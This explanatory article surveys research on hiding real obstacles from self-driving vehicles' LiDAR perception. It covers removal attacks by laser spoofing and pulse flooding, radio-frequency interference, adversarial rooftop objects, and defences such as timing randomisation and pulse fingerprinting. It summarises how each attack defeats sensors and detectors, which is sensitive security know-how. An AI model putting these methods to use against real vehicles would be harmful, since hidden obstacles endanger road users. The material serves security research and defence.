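# Attacks that hide real obstacles from LiDAR perception, and why temporal consistency checks can miss them

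## How does a self-driving vehicle find obstacles with LiDAR?

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser pulses. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR sensor, usually on the roof, and use its measurements to find cars, pedestrians and other obstacles around them. Researchers have shown several ways to make a real obstacle disappear from the list of obstacles the vehicle uses to plan its path, even though the sensor is still running. These are called object hiding attacks. One proposed safeguard, the temporal consistency check, compares each new scan with a prediction based on earlier scans and raises an alarm if there is an abrupt change. The check can miss an obstacle that has been hidden ever since it came into range, because its absence causes no abrupt change. How an obstacle can be hidden depends on the steps between the laser pulse and the driving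 decision.

### From a laser pulse to a point cloud

A LiDAR sensor fires a very short pulse of infrared light in a known direction and times the reflection. The light travels out and back, so the range is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light:

range = (speed of light × delay) / 2

Light reflected by a surface 20 m away returns after about 133 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give these short intervals as one reason such sensors are hard to make both cheap and robust.

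The reflection of one pulse is called a return. The sensor combines the return's range with the pulse's direction to get a point in three-dimensional space, and it also records the strength of the reflection. Most sensors in the attack literature sweep the surroundings by rotating a vertical stack of lasers, each at its own fixed angle. The sensor in Hesai's *PandarXT 32-Channel Medium-Range Mechanical LiDAR User Manual* (2023) has 32 lasers spaced one degree apart. At ten rotations a second, each laser takes a measurement every 0.18 degrees, so the sensor takes 64,000 measurements per rotation. One complete scan is a frame, and its points form a point cloud.

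A LiDAR sensor records no point when a pulse's reflection doesn't come back. Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* gives the example of a pulse fired at the sky, for which the sensor reports a distance of zero. It reports the same zero for any other pulse that yields no measurement, so a missing point doesn't prove that the road is clear in that direction. An opaque object also blocks pulses from reaching the region behind it, and this region without returns is called the object's LiDAR shadow.

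A single pulse can produce more than one return, because the beam widens as it travels and may hit the edge of a car before the rest reaches the wall beyond. Velodyne's sensor can report the strongest return, the last one, or both, which doubles the data. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) explain in *You Can't See Me* that spinning sensors on self-driving vehicles usually keep only the strongest return by default, on the assumption that it comes from a nearby obstacle and matters more. However, a road sign or licence plate reflects so efficiently that its return can be stronger than one from a nearer surface.

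Another rule discards points very close to the sensor. Rangefinders have a minimum operating range, and Gammelli and colleagues warn of spurious readings from anything nearer. Rain and the vehicle's own roof also produce reflections that should not make the vehicle brake. Manufacturers therefore state a minimum distance, between 5 cm and 1 m according to Cao and colleagues, and the system drops any point inside it. The sensor's firmware, the driver program that passes the data on, and the driving software may each apply this near-range filter. If the sensor is set to keep a single return per direction and that return falls inside the minimum distance, the system has no point for that direction and misses any surface farther along the same line.

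Even without interference, the number of points on an obstacle drops quickly with distance. A car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, directly ahead and facing away, spans about 5.2 degrees horizontally at 20 m and 2.6 degrees at 40 m. With the Hesai sensor's spacing, the car gets roughly 29 columns and 4 rows at 20 m, or about 115 points, and 14 columns and 2 rows at 40 m, or 28 points. Doubling the distance halves both the columns and the rows, leaving about a quarter of the points. At 80 m the car is a single row of about seven points. That is also the maximum distance at which Hesai specifies detection of a dark surface, one that reflects 10% of the light. A sensor with more lasers records more points at each distance, but the number falls at the same rate.

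### From points to a list of obstacles

The driving software first removes points from the point cloud that belong to the ground or to buildings, trees and other things off the road, partly to save computing time. It passes the remaining points to the detector, usually a neural network. Because the points are irregularly spaced, many detectors first sort them into a grid of small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars) that a network can process efficiently.

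For each object, the detector outputs a box with a position, length, width, height and heading, a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also lets in more false ones. Cao and colleagues report default thresholds of 0.1 in Baidu's Apollo driving software, and 0.5 for vehicles and 0.6 for pedestrians in PointPillars, a widely studied detector. Scores from different detectors are not on the same scale, so Apollo's lower threshold does not by itself mean that it misses fewer real objects. *IMM-MOT* (2025), a paper on object tracking, criticises fixed thresholds in general because they discard real objects along with false ones.

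An attacker can hide an obstacle by pushing its score below the threshold, without reducing it to zero. Pedestrians tend to start closer to the threshold than cars do. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Apollo's detector gave randomly chosen vehicles an average score of 0.83 and pedestrians 0.64. The study also included a version of Autoware, another open driving system, that does not use scores. It groups neighbouring points into clusters, and an obstacle disappears from its output when the cluster has no points left.

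A detector's list describes one moment. The tracker then links boxes across frames so that the vehicle can estimate speeds and tell one car from another. It predicts where each known object should now be and looks for a new detection to match. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (2020), which introduced the widely used CenterPoint detector, matches boxes by the distance between their centres after allowing for motion. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) matches them by how much they overlap. In the 2025 system, an unmatched detection starts a new track, which is confirmed after a set number of consecutive matches. The system deletes a track that goes unmatched for a set number of frames, a practice that *Immortal Tracker* (2021) had proposed abandoning.

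For example, a tracker that tolerates three missed detections at ten frames a second will keep an undetected car on its list for 0.3 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 m. This is long enough to cover brief gaps in the detector's output, but it doesn't help with a car that the detector never reported, because the tracker has no track of that car to maintain.

A single-frame detector uses only the latest scan, while a multi-frame detector also uses earlier scans or the results it computed from them. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates LiDAR attacks on recorded drives, compared nine detectors, four of which used between 4 and 32 frames. Earlier frames help a detector find an object whose points suddenly vanish, but only to some extent. When the simulation deleted points around the target from only the newest frame, the attack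 succeeded against a four-frame version of CenterPoint in about 47% of cases. Deleting them from all four frames raised the rate to about 90%. Once the newest frame was intact again, the rate fell to about 15%, although the other three frames still lacked the points. The detector relies mainly on the current frame and uses earlier ones mostly to refine what it finds there.

Camera fusion adds image evidence to the LiDAR data. *Easy-Poly* (2025) groups fusion designs by whether they combine the two sensors' raw data (early fusion), intermediate features (deep fusion), or high-level features and finished detections (late fusion). The way a design combines them can affect whether it detects an object hidden from LiDAR. Frustum-ConvNet, one of three fusion models that Cao and colleagues tested, starts with regions of the camera image that may contain an object, then examines the LiDAR points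 in the matching wedge of space. AVOD computes features from both sensors and merges them. Autoware's fusion runs separate camera and LiDAR detections and confirms an obstacle only if the two overlap by at least half in the image. This rule can reject an object that exists only in the LiDAR data, but it also rejects a pedestrian whom the camera detects and the LiDAR misses.

The tracked list then goes to software that predicts where each object will move, to a planner that chooses a path and speed, and to a controller that steers and brakes. This kind of planner treats any stretch of road with no listed object as free. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards end-to-end designs, in which a single learned model maps sensor data straight to driving actions. Cao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested detectors that output separate objects, so their results cannot be applied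 to an end-to-end vehicle without new tests.

### When does a detection count?

A predicted box almost never matches the real object exactly, so evaluators need a rule for what is close enough. They usually use the overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume or area that two boxes share divided by the volume or area that they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. Many studies require a strict 0.7 for cars. If a detector gets the size and heading of a 4.5 m car exactly right but places the box 0.8 m too far forward, the score is 3.7 / 5.3, or just under 0.7, and the detection counts as a miss even though a planner would still brake for that box.

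Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Both depend on the confidence threshold. To get a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, evaluators lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, which is called average precision. Most papers rank detectors by the mean of average precision over several classes.

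Average precision is a poor way to detect hidden objects because it is calculated across every object in the dataset. With the narrowest removal sector in *ATLAS*, the attack hid its chosen target 90% of the time, but CenterPoint's mean average precision fell only from 65.7 to 64.3 out of 100.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the intended error, so it means little unless that error is defined. Zhang and colleagues count a removal as successful if no predicted box overlaps the target with a score of at least 0.7, so a badly placed box counts as a success for the attacker. Cao and colleagues count a success when the confidence score drops below the default threshold or, for Autoware's clusters, when every point is gone. Because these criteria differ, the two rates are not interchangeable.

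Detectors also miss obstacles when there is no attack. For their fusion tests, Cao and colleagues selected 100 vehicles and 100 pedestrians that Apollo's detector had found with high confidence. Before any attack, Frustum-ConvNet detected 72% of those vehicles, AVOD 82% and Autoware's fusion 44%. An attack success rate reported without such a baseline includes failures that would have happened anyway.

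### Hidden objects and ghost objects

Much of the research on LiDAR attacks concerns the opposite error, in which the attacker adds points and the detector reports an object that does not exist. Such a ghost object can make a vehicle brake hard on an empty road, while a hidden object can keep it from braking at all. Later software can check a ghost's points and bounding box for inconsistencies, but it can't do the same for a hidden object, which is missing from the list of detected objects it examines.

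Across the nine detectors in *ATLAS*, those that coped best with removed points tended to be the easiest to fool with injected points, which create ghost objects. In the widest removal setting, attacks hid the target from CenterPoint in 77% of cases and from PTT, a 32-frame detector with the highest accuracy on clean data, in 50%. With the densest ghosts fixed in place on the road, attacks succeeded in 32% of cases against CenterPoint and 50% against PTT. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from a common training practice, in which developers paste recorded objects into other scans to give the network more examples, which also accustoms it to inserted shapes. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, but the difference is reason enough not to use results on ghosts as evidence about hiding.

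An attack can hide an obstacle by interfering with the LiDAR measurement, the detector, or the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. A removal attack targets the measurement by deleting the obstacle's points from the point cloud or displacing them, which leaves the detector little or nothing to find. An adversarial object targets the detector. The obstacle still produces points, but a physical object on or near it changes the overall pattern so that the detector misses it. The vehicle also moves while its LiDAR turns, by about 1.4 m per frame at 50 km/h, so software uses the motion estimate to shift the points to where they would have been at a single instant. If the estimate is false, the points are shifted to the wrong places.

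## How can laser interference remove a real obstacle from the point cloud?

A basic LiDAR sensor cannot check that the light it detects came from its own laser, so a second laser aimed at the sensor can produce false returns that become points in the cloud. Early experiments used these to create ghost objects. But if the sensor keeps only one return per direction, a false point in front of or behind a real surface replaces the point on that surface. Removal attacks use this effect. They differ mainly in where they move the points and in how closely the false pulses must be synchronized with the sensor's own.

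### Pushing points behind the obstacle

*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to hide objects using false laser returns. The attacker's laser produces a return with a longer delay than the true one, so the sensor records a point farther along the same line. A point that belonged on the rear of a car now appears beyond the car. The scan contains as many points as before, but fewer lie inside the box where the detector should find the car.

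Hau and colleagues simulated the attack. They took 3,769 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, displaced up to 200 points on an object, and ran two LiDAR-only detectors, PointRCNN and Point-GNN, on the edited scans. The limit of 200 points within a 10-degree sector matched what other laboratories had by then injected with a real laser.

With 200 displaced points, average precision for cars fell from 78.6 to 31.1 on PointRCNN and from 88.8 to 28.0 on Point-GNN. These figures are for objects that KITTI grades as moderately difficult, based on their size and how much other things cover them. For cars graded easy, precision fell by about half. Precision fell most for cyclists, from 64.4 to 3.7 on Point-GNN, while for pedestrians it fell by about the same proportion as for cars. Displacing just ten points lowered PointRCNN's precision for pedestrians by about 12 percentage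 points but barely changed Point-GNN's.

Average precision is more informative here than in the *ATLAS* benchmark because Hau and colleagues attacked objects of a class throughout the scenes, rather than one target among many. It still doesn't measure how many objects were hidden, because a detected object's box can also fail the overlap test if it shifts backwards with the displaced points.

The attack affected nearby objects much less. Hau and colleagues write that it "does not drastically damage the recall for front-near objects", although they saw some effect even within 11 m. The number of points explains most of this. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 2,000 points for a complete car close in front of the sensor. Displacing 200 points would leave nine tenths of that car in place, but may remove a distant cyclist entirely.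 The simulated obstacle would therefore often reappear as the vehicle approached. That doesn't make the attack harmless, since a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop under hard braking, plus the distance it covers during the reaction time. Hau and colleagues left testing with a physical laser to future work.

### Pulling points inside the minimum distance

Cao and colleagues used a real sensor to show that points can be shifted toward it and then lost. In their Physical Removal Attack, the false returns appear to come from within the sensor's minimum distance, so the near-range filter deletes them, leaving a gap where the obstacle was. The attack works without knowledge of the detector.

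Lowering the minimum distance in the driving software would not prevent this attack, because the sensor's firmware has its own limit, which the vehicle's developers usually cannot change. The attack relies on the sensor having a minimum distance, and Sato and colleagues mention one sensor that has none, Hesai's XT32, which can report distances down to zero.

Although the single-return default helps explain removal, switching it off did not prevent removal on the sensor Cao and colleagues tested. When they set the sensor to report two returns per direction, a traffic cone still disappeared. They attribute this to false returns so intense that the sensor registered no others.

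They first measured how wide a gap one laser can make. They placed a 16-laser Velodyne sensor indoors, 2.5 m from the interfering laser, and widened the affected sector step by step. The number of deleted points grew by about 80 per degree until the sector reached roughly 45 degrees. The sensor's 16 lasers each measure every 0.2 degrees, which normally produces 80 points per degree, or 3,600 across 45 degrees, so the interference removed every point in the sector. Beyond 45 degrees the removal became unstable because the sensor's optics accept light only from a limited range of directions and the interfering beam weakens towards its edge.

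At ordinary distances, a reach of 45 degrees covers a sector wider than the obstacle. A car 1.8 m wide fills that much of the view only when it is about 2 m from the sensor. The laser therefore doesn't have to be directly beside the obstacle it hides.

The smaller tests confirm this. A traffic cone vanished completely when the affected sector was 6 degrees wide at distances of 2 and 3 m, and 4 degrees wide at 4 m. In an outdoor test, a pedestrian crossed 4 m in front of a stationary car with the sensor on its roof. When the pedestrian entered the affected sector, the number of points on their body fell to zero, and the cluster that Autoware had formed from those points disappeared. The points and the cluster returned when the pedestrian walked out on the other side, about 17 seconds after entering. Cao and colleagues also tried the attack on slowly moving vehicles.

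In outdoor tests at up to 10 m, Cao and colleagues removed fewer points as distance increased, and fewer by day than by night. Sato and colleagues repeated the work on the same sensor model with a better-aligned beam and removed over 6,600 points, about 65% more than the original result. In daylight at 10 m, they could still place more than 6,500 false points, compared with fewer than 1,000 for Cao and colleagues. The earlier decline therefore seems to reflect the first team's apparatus rather than a natural limit, such as sunlight masking the false pulses, and tells us little about how far such interference can reach.

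When attackers could affect only 200 points, they had to rely on the detector missing an object that was still mostly in the point cloud. With several thousand points, they can empty a whole frustum, the wedge of space that spreads outwards from the sensor, and no longer depend on that failure. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) distinguishes hiding attacks that affect a whole frustum from those that alter individual points, and describes the frustum attacks as more powerful.

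### How much of an obstacle has to disappear?

Even so, a detector can lose an obstacle well before all of the obstacle's points are gone. To find out when this happens, Cao and colleagues reused the recorded KITTI cars and pedestrians from their fusion tests, at distances from 6 to 28 m. They deleted all the points in a sector, which they widened one degree at a time. The table shows the width at which each detector lost the object, meaning that the score fell below the threshold or, for Autoware, that the cluster was empty.

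| | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 6° | 2° |
| Apollo | 15° | 3° |
| Autoware | 23° | 8° |
| Sector that removes every point on the object | 24° | 8° |

All these widths, which show how much deletion each detector can tolerate, come from edited scans in which the deletion is perfect. The 45-degree result comes from a laser attack on a real sensor. The conclusion that the attack is strong enough combines the two kinds of evidence. It is fairly safe at the short distances of the indoor test, because even the widest entry, 24 degrees, is little more than half of the measured 45 degrees.

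Pedestrians vanish sooner mainly because they are narrow. A person 0.6 m wide, standing 10 m away, spans about 3.4 degrees. At the same distance, the rear of a car spans about 10 degrees and its side about 25. A two-degree gap therefore removes more than half of the pedestrian but less than a tenth of a car seen from the side. Pedestrians also start with lower confidence scores, so a smaller drop is enough to hide them. Even in this sample of high-scoring objects, Apollo's detector gave cars an average score of 0.95 and pedestrians 0.71.

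Autoware's clustering kept detecting the obstacle longest because it needs only a few remaining points, in any shape. The neural detectors need a pattern, so they can miss an object that still has plenty of points if part of the pattern is missing. Saliency studies, which trace a detection to the points that contributed most to it, found in 2024 and 2026 that detectors depend heavily on small parts of an object.

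The 15-degree width for Apollo may overstate how easily a car becomes invisible to the planner. In some scans, the points left over from a car merged with a neighbouring obstacle, or Apollo's software split them into several objects. Cao and colleagues reasonably scored these cases as zero, because the detector had failed to identify the car, but a vehicle on the road might still slow down for the merged or split obstacle.

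Some detectors fail only after more points disappear. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues estimated from road tests that at least 95% of a pedestrian's points had to disappear before their detector failed completely. Many of the same researchers had earlier worked on *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, but the two studies used different sensors, detectors and thresholds, and no single fraction seems to hold for every setup.

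Training data also affect how easily a detector can be made to miss an obstacle. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato and colleagues compared versions of PointPillars trained on five different datasets. The versions trained on data from Lyft and nuScenes could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made it hard to hide a car from them, but they were also the most likely to accept injected ghost objects. The versions trained on Waymo's data or used in Apollo were easier to hide a car from but less likely to accept ghosts. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off across nine detectors, and these results show it within a single design. A developer could reduce the risk of hidden objects by choosing different training data, but the vehicle would brake more often for objects that aren't there.

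### Flooding the sensor with pulses

Both the Object Removal Attack and the Physical Removal Attack place false points at chosen distances, so the attacker must know when the sensor will fire in each direction. The 16-laser Velodyne sensor used in most early studies fires in a fixed, published pattern. Newer sensors often don't, so researchers looked for interference that works without synchronisation.

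An earlier method dazzled the sensor with a strong continuous beam. According to Sato and colleagues, the best demonstration of this had hidden a metal plate about 40 cm across for less than four seconds. Their own method, high-frequency removal, replaces the continuous beam with a rapid stream of pulses. These come faster than the sensor's own pulses, so at least one arrives each time the sensor waits for a reflection. The attacker doesn't know how long after the sensor's pulse it will arrive, and the sensor computes an essentially random distance. The points on the obstacle's surface therefore scatter to random positions along their lines of sight, or disappear if the computed distance is outside the sensor's minimum and maximum range.

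*WIP: Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), an early report of this kind of interference, reported removing more than 72% of the points in a 10 by 10 m area and described removing real vehicles. The full study covered nine sensors, six of them from the newer generation, and gave removal figures for seven. On two older Velodyne sensors, flooding removed 78% and 72% of the points in the affected sector, compared with 97% and 83% for the Physical Removal Attack. Flooding is cruder and leaves some real points, but it also worked on newer sensors that vary their timing, removing 80% of the points on a Livox sensor and 91% on a short-range Intel sensor.

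In this study, flooding removed only 28 points on a sensor from Ouster because the researchers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength, so the result doesn't measure the sensor's resistance. On RoboSense's Helios, the removal rate was only 25% across an exceptionally tall field of view. In the central band, where cars and pedestrians appear, the rate was similar to that of the other sensors.

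To test the whole chain physically, Sato and colleagues put five real cars in front of a stationary sensor and passed the scans to Apollo's version of PointPillars. The detector found the cars without interference, but missed all five with it in each of 100 consecutive frames, a little over ten seconds.

The noise makes this kind of removal conspicuous. Sato and colleagues compare it to salt-and-pepper noise in an image and suggest that software could look for it, since such scatter rarely occurs naturally. But finding the disturbed region does not restore what was there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the jammed points as nearly random, with no structure left from which to recover the scene. It proposes working instead from the full waveform, the record of received light over time that a sensor normally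 reduces to a single distance.

### What timing randomisation and fingerprinting prevent

When several vehicles with LiDAR drive close together, each sensor may pick up the others' light. To reduce this interference, many newer sensors shift the firing time of each pulse by a random amount, and some mark their pulses so that the receiver can recognise them. Both features also hinder attackers, although they were not designed to.

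Timing randomisation stops an attacker from controlling where a false point lands. Sato and colleagues measured this randomisation on five sensors and found that, converted to distance, its standard deviation ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m. The Physical Removal Attack needs to place its points inside a zone at most about a metre deep, so even the sensor with the least variation would scatter most of them outside it. The Object Removal Attack needs less precise distances, but it also assumes that the false return is timed to the victim's pulse.

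Flooding doesn't require the attacker to predict the sensor's timing, and it is unclear whether randomising that timing protects against it. Sato and colleagues simulated removal in 15 scenes with a car between 0 and 14 m ahead, and counted a success only if no predicted box overlapped the car at all. Success rates were on average 35% lower with the Helios, which randomises its timing, than with an older Velodyne sensor, which doesn't. They attribute the difference to randomisation, but they also explain that a flood of pulses hits every measurement whether or not the attacker can predict it. The two sensors also differ in their optics and scanning pattern, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason for the lower success rates.

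Pulse fingerprinting addresses flooding more directly. For each measurement, the sensor sends two pulses separated by a varying interval and accepts a reflection only if the interval matches. At first this seemed to work very well. On Hesai's XT32, flooding removed 113 points, about 2% of those in the sector, and the attack's simulated success rate was 63% lower on average than on the older Velodyne sensor. In the study's driving simulation, the XT32 was the only sensor for which removal never led to a collision, but Apollo's detector still failed to detect the car in 32% of the static scenes.

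The sensor's measurements are not perfect, so it has to accept any interval close enough to the one it sent. This tolerance is the weak point, because some pairs of pulses in a dense stream of false pulses will have the right spacing by chance. This happens more often as the stream gets denser.

Making the fingerprint more elaborate shortens the sensor's range. Eye-safety rules cap the total power, so if a sensor divides a measurement among N pulses, each can carry only 1/N of that power. Sato and colleagues estimate that this reduces the range to about 1/√N of its original value, so going from one pulse to four would halve it. They suggest finding codes that need fewer pulses or using wavelengths that are less harmful to the eye.

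In 2025, the second study by Sato and colleagues overturned the encouraging result for fingerprinting. They tested three fingerprinted sensors. Ordinary flooding worked on one of them but removed at most about 20% of the points on the other two. The team then acted as an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, and concentrated the interference on the part of each scan that contained the target. Within a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, this removed all the points on Hesai's AT128 and 96% on the XT32, the same model that had lost only 2% in the earlier study. In an outdoor test, a detector using the XT32's data missed a car parked 12 m away in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

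Fingerprinting still made the attack harder because it forced the attackers to follow the sensor's scan at least roughly, which flooding had made unnecessary, and limited the area they could clear. When they widened the sector to 60 degrees, removal dropped to 38% on the XT32 but stayed at 90% on the AT128. Sato and colleagues still recommend the newer sensors for these reasons, and urge manufacturers to strengthen both features now that they serve a security purpose. They also want vehicles to check for noise that reveals an attack and respond safely, such as by slowing down.

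A stronger fingerprint need not mean more pulses. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a prototype sensor chip designed to vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval between them. The receiver accepts a pair only if it passes both tests:

|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ time tolerance

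|measured strength ratio − sent strength ratio| ≤ ratio tolerance

The strength of a single reflection can't show whether it is genuine, because it depends on the distance and colour of the surface. These affect both reflections in a pair equally, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. If the sensor sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3, and a dark wall returns a hundredth of each, the ratio is still 5 to 3. A pair of false pulses that happens to have the right interval will usually have the wrong ratio.

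Nonaka and colleagues, who include several researchers from the flooding studies, tested the idea on a pedestrian 40 m away. Flooding destroyed every measurement of the pedestrian without the new fingerprint, but 73% survived with it, and the pedestrian remained visible in the point cloud. Most of the detectors described above would probably still find the pedestrian after a 27% loss, but the group did not run a detector on the result.

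The researchers also have not yet demonstrated the check in real time, with both pulses in a single measurement. Instead, they scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at a different strength each time, and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards. They tested it indoors and only against the original flooding attack, so how well the design would work against the adaptive version is unknown. They acknowledge that stopping an attacker who captures the sensor's own pulses and sends them back would require a different defence.

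### Interference that does not use light

Fingerprints of this kind authenticate light, but Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, bypassed the optics and disturbed the sensor's electronics with radio-frequency waves. They tested five commercial sensors and achieved removal on all of them, counting points as removed if they disappeared or moved by more than a metre on average. They could make all the points vanish on two sensors, but only some on the other three, which encode their laser pulses. Jin and colleagues suspect that the waves reached some circuits and not others, so the encoding may not explain the difference.

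There are two proposed explanations for the missing points. Strong interference can overload the receiving circuit, so it no longer registers the real reflection. It can also corrupt the sensors that monitor the device's temperature and voltage. The LiDAR then treats the corrupted readings as a fault and marks its points as invalid.

To distinguish an overloaded receiver from a false fault alarm, the researchers slowly reduced the interference. An overloaded receiver should recover gradually, whereas a false alarm should end all at once when the readings return to the permitted range. They observed both patterns, depending on the frequency. The diagnostic readings also supported the false alarm explanation. A temperature sensor that should have shown about 40 °C swung between −200 and 150 °C while the points were missing.

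Distance is the main limitation. In outdoor tests with a stationary sensor, Jin and colleagues hid a car from PointPillars at up to 5.5 m from the interfering antenna, and only from favourable angles. Within 1.5 m the angle made no difference, because the sensor lost its entire point cloud. According to their comparison, laser attacks have worked from more than 30 m away. However, radio waves need much less precise aim than a laser beam. The team also tested the method on moving vehicles.

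Jin and colleagues recommend better shielding and filtering, and stricter standards for electromagnetic compatibility, because all five products were already on the market. When the interference works by triggering a false fault alarm, the vehicle also receives a warning that laser attacks do not provide. A LiDAR on a public road would never be at −200 °C, so software that reads the diagnostic data could treat such a value as a sign that the road may not be empty even though the point cloud is.

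## How can objects placed in the scene hide an obstacle?

Timing randomisation, fingerprinting and shielding protect the sensor's distance measurements, but they don't help when those measurements are correct and the detector still misses the obstacle. Adversarial objects cause this kind of failure. A mirror instead redirects the sensor's own pulses.

### Why a detector can miss what the sensor measured

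A person looking at a point cloud would treat any solid shape in the lane as an obstacle, even without knowing what it was. A neural detector has no such rule and is instead trained to give high scores to patterns of points that people have labelled as cars or pedestrians. Its score for an unfamiliar pattern depends on how it generalises from those examples, and may not be sensible.

Baidu's Apollo 2.0, for example, sorts the points into vertical columns and describes each column with eight numbers, including the height of the highest point, the average height and the number of points. The network receives only these numbers. If someone straps cargo to a car's roof, the cargo's points fall into the same columns as the car's and change all three values. The columns may then no longer resemble those of an ordinary car, even though every point is accurate.

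Apollo next groups the columns that the network scores as likely to contain an obstacle. It keeps a group only if the average confidence passes the threshold and the group has more than three points. Apollo will drop even an object with hundreds of points if the network's scores are too low.

Unusual cargo may lower the detector's score only slightly, but an attacker can search for a shape that lowers it much further. In a white-box search, the attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate which changes to the shape will help. In a black-box search, the attacker sees only the detector's output, so they try changes and keep those that reduce the score. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers, where slight changes to the pixels can change the predicted class. Attacks on LiDAR must rely mainly on shape, because the sensor measures geometry and records little about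 a surface's appearance.

Research on adversarial objects has focused on neural detectors, so it offers little evidence about programs like Autoware's clustering, which don't use learned patterns that an object could disrupt.

### From hiding an object to hiding a car

In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) designed objects that Apollo 2.0 would miss when they stood alone on the road. They first inserted simulated objects into a scan of a real street and calculated where the sensor's beams would land. Over 45 combinations of position and orientation, the white-box search succeeded in 71% of cases for the smaller of two object sizes and 51% for the larger. The black-box search succeeded in 62% and 36%, respectively.

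They also designed a single object to work across a range of placements. Apollo missed it in 96 of 100 new positions within half a metre of the intended ones, and in 91 of 100 between half a metre and a metre away. They then printed the object at full size, put it on a road and drove past with a 64-laser sensor. When they ran Apollo on the recording, it missed the object in all 36 frames. Apollo detected a plain box of the same size, in the same place, in 12 of 18 frames.

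The plain box is a useful comparison because it shows that Apollo could detect an object of that size. But Apollo missed the box a third of the time, and successive frames from one drive are not independent trials. The study treated each frame separately, without the tracker. It also covered only one detector, so it provides no evidence of transfer, meaning that an object designed against one detector also works against another.

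An attacker gains more by hiding something that was already dangerous. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that hides a car when placed on its roof. They reported an 80% success rate, which later papers often cite. "Physically realizable" means that someone could manufacture the object and that a real sensor could produce its points. The team evaluated the attack by adding a simulated object to recorded KITTI scans, using 6,544 cars, and reported no test with a manufactured one.

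Tu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector found the car before the object was placed on its roof but not afterwards. A detection required an overlap score above 0.7, as seen from above, so an attack that only misplaced the box also counted, as in *ATLAS*. The table shows how often an object designed against one detector hid cars from each of the four detectors tested.

| Object designed against | PIXOR | PIXOR (density) | PointRCNN | PointPillars |
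|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| PIXOR (density) | 66% | 81% | 20% | 8% |
| PointRCNN | 33% | 34% | 32% | 21% |
| PointPillars | 55% | 38% | 28% | 58% |

The 80% figure is for one version of PIXOR, a detector that uses a top-down view of the scene. The standard version records only whether each small cube of space contains a point, while the density version also reflects how many points are nearby. Objects designed against either version worked well against the other but poorly against PointPillars. An object designed against PointPillars hid more than half of the cars from standard PIXOR. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a vehicle uses could therefore have a success rate far below 80%.

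PointRCNN was the hardest to fool. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because it proposes a possible box for every point, so a nearby car with many points produces many proposals, and the attacker has to suppress them all. The attack's success rate against PointRCNN was close to zero for cars near the sensor and rose with distance. The density version of PIXOR showed the opposite pattern, with nearby cars the easiest to hide.

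Ordinary cargo, such as furniture, could have some of the same effect even if nobody intended it. In tests of six kinds of everyday objects on the roof, standard PIXOR lost between 14% and 27% of the cars when the objects had not been adapted to fool it. After small changes that left the objects recognisable, it lost between 23% and 69%.

When Tu and colleagues added random rooftop objects to PIXOR's training data, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 14%, even though they designed a new adversarial object against the retrained detector. Average precision on ordinary scenes did not drop. The lower success rate supports the view that the detector was vulnerable partly because its original training data contained few cars with anything on the roof.

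*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replicated Tu's method on five detectors and found smaller effects. Bird's-eye-view average precision fell by between 2% and 16% of its original value. It fell by 12% for PointPillars, whereas Tu and colleagues had hidden 58% of cars from that detector. These figures measure different things, because a car detected with reduced confidence can still contribute to average precision. The apparent size of the threat therefore depends heavily on the measure, and the gap doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

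Cheng and colleagues also put a plain object of the same initial size on the roof as a control. On KITTI data, it lowered the precision of one detector, PV-RCNN, more than Tu's designed object did. In scans from the CARLA driving simulator, it impaired two of the five detectors more than any designed object did. Some of the effect may therefore come from the presence of an unfamiliar object, and a test without a plain control can't separate this from the effect of the design. The group's own physical test was small, using a printed object on a small car, and they did not include it in their formal evaluation.

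### Does the effect survive changes in distance and angle?

Each time the vehicle moves, the sensor records a slightly different set of points from a real object. *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the main reason why designs that work on a computer often fail on the road. At 50 m, beams 0.2 degrees apart land 17.5 cm apart. A smaller detail may fall between two beams, so a small movement of the sensor can make it appear or disappear. In an indoor comparison, moving the sensor greatly changed the points recorded from an intricate object but had little effect on those from a box.

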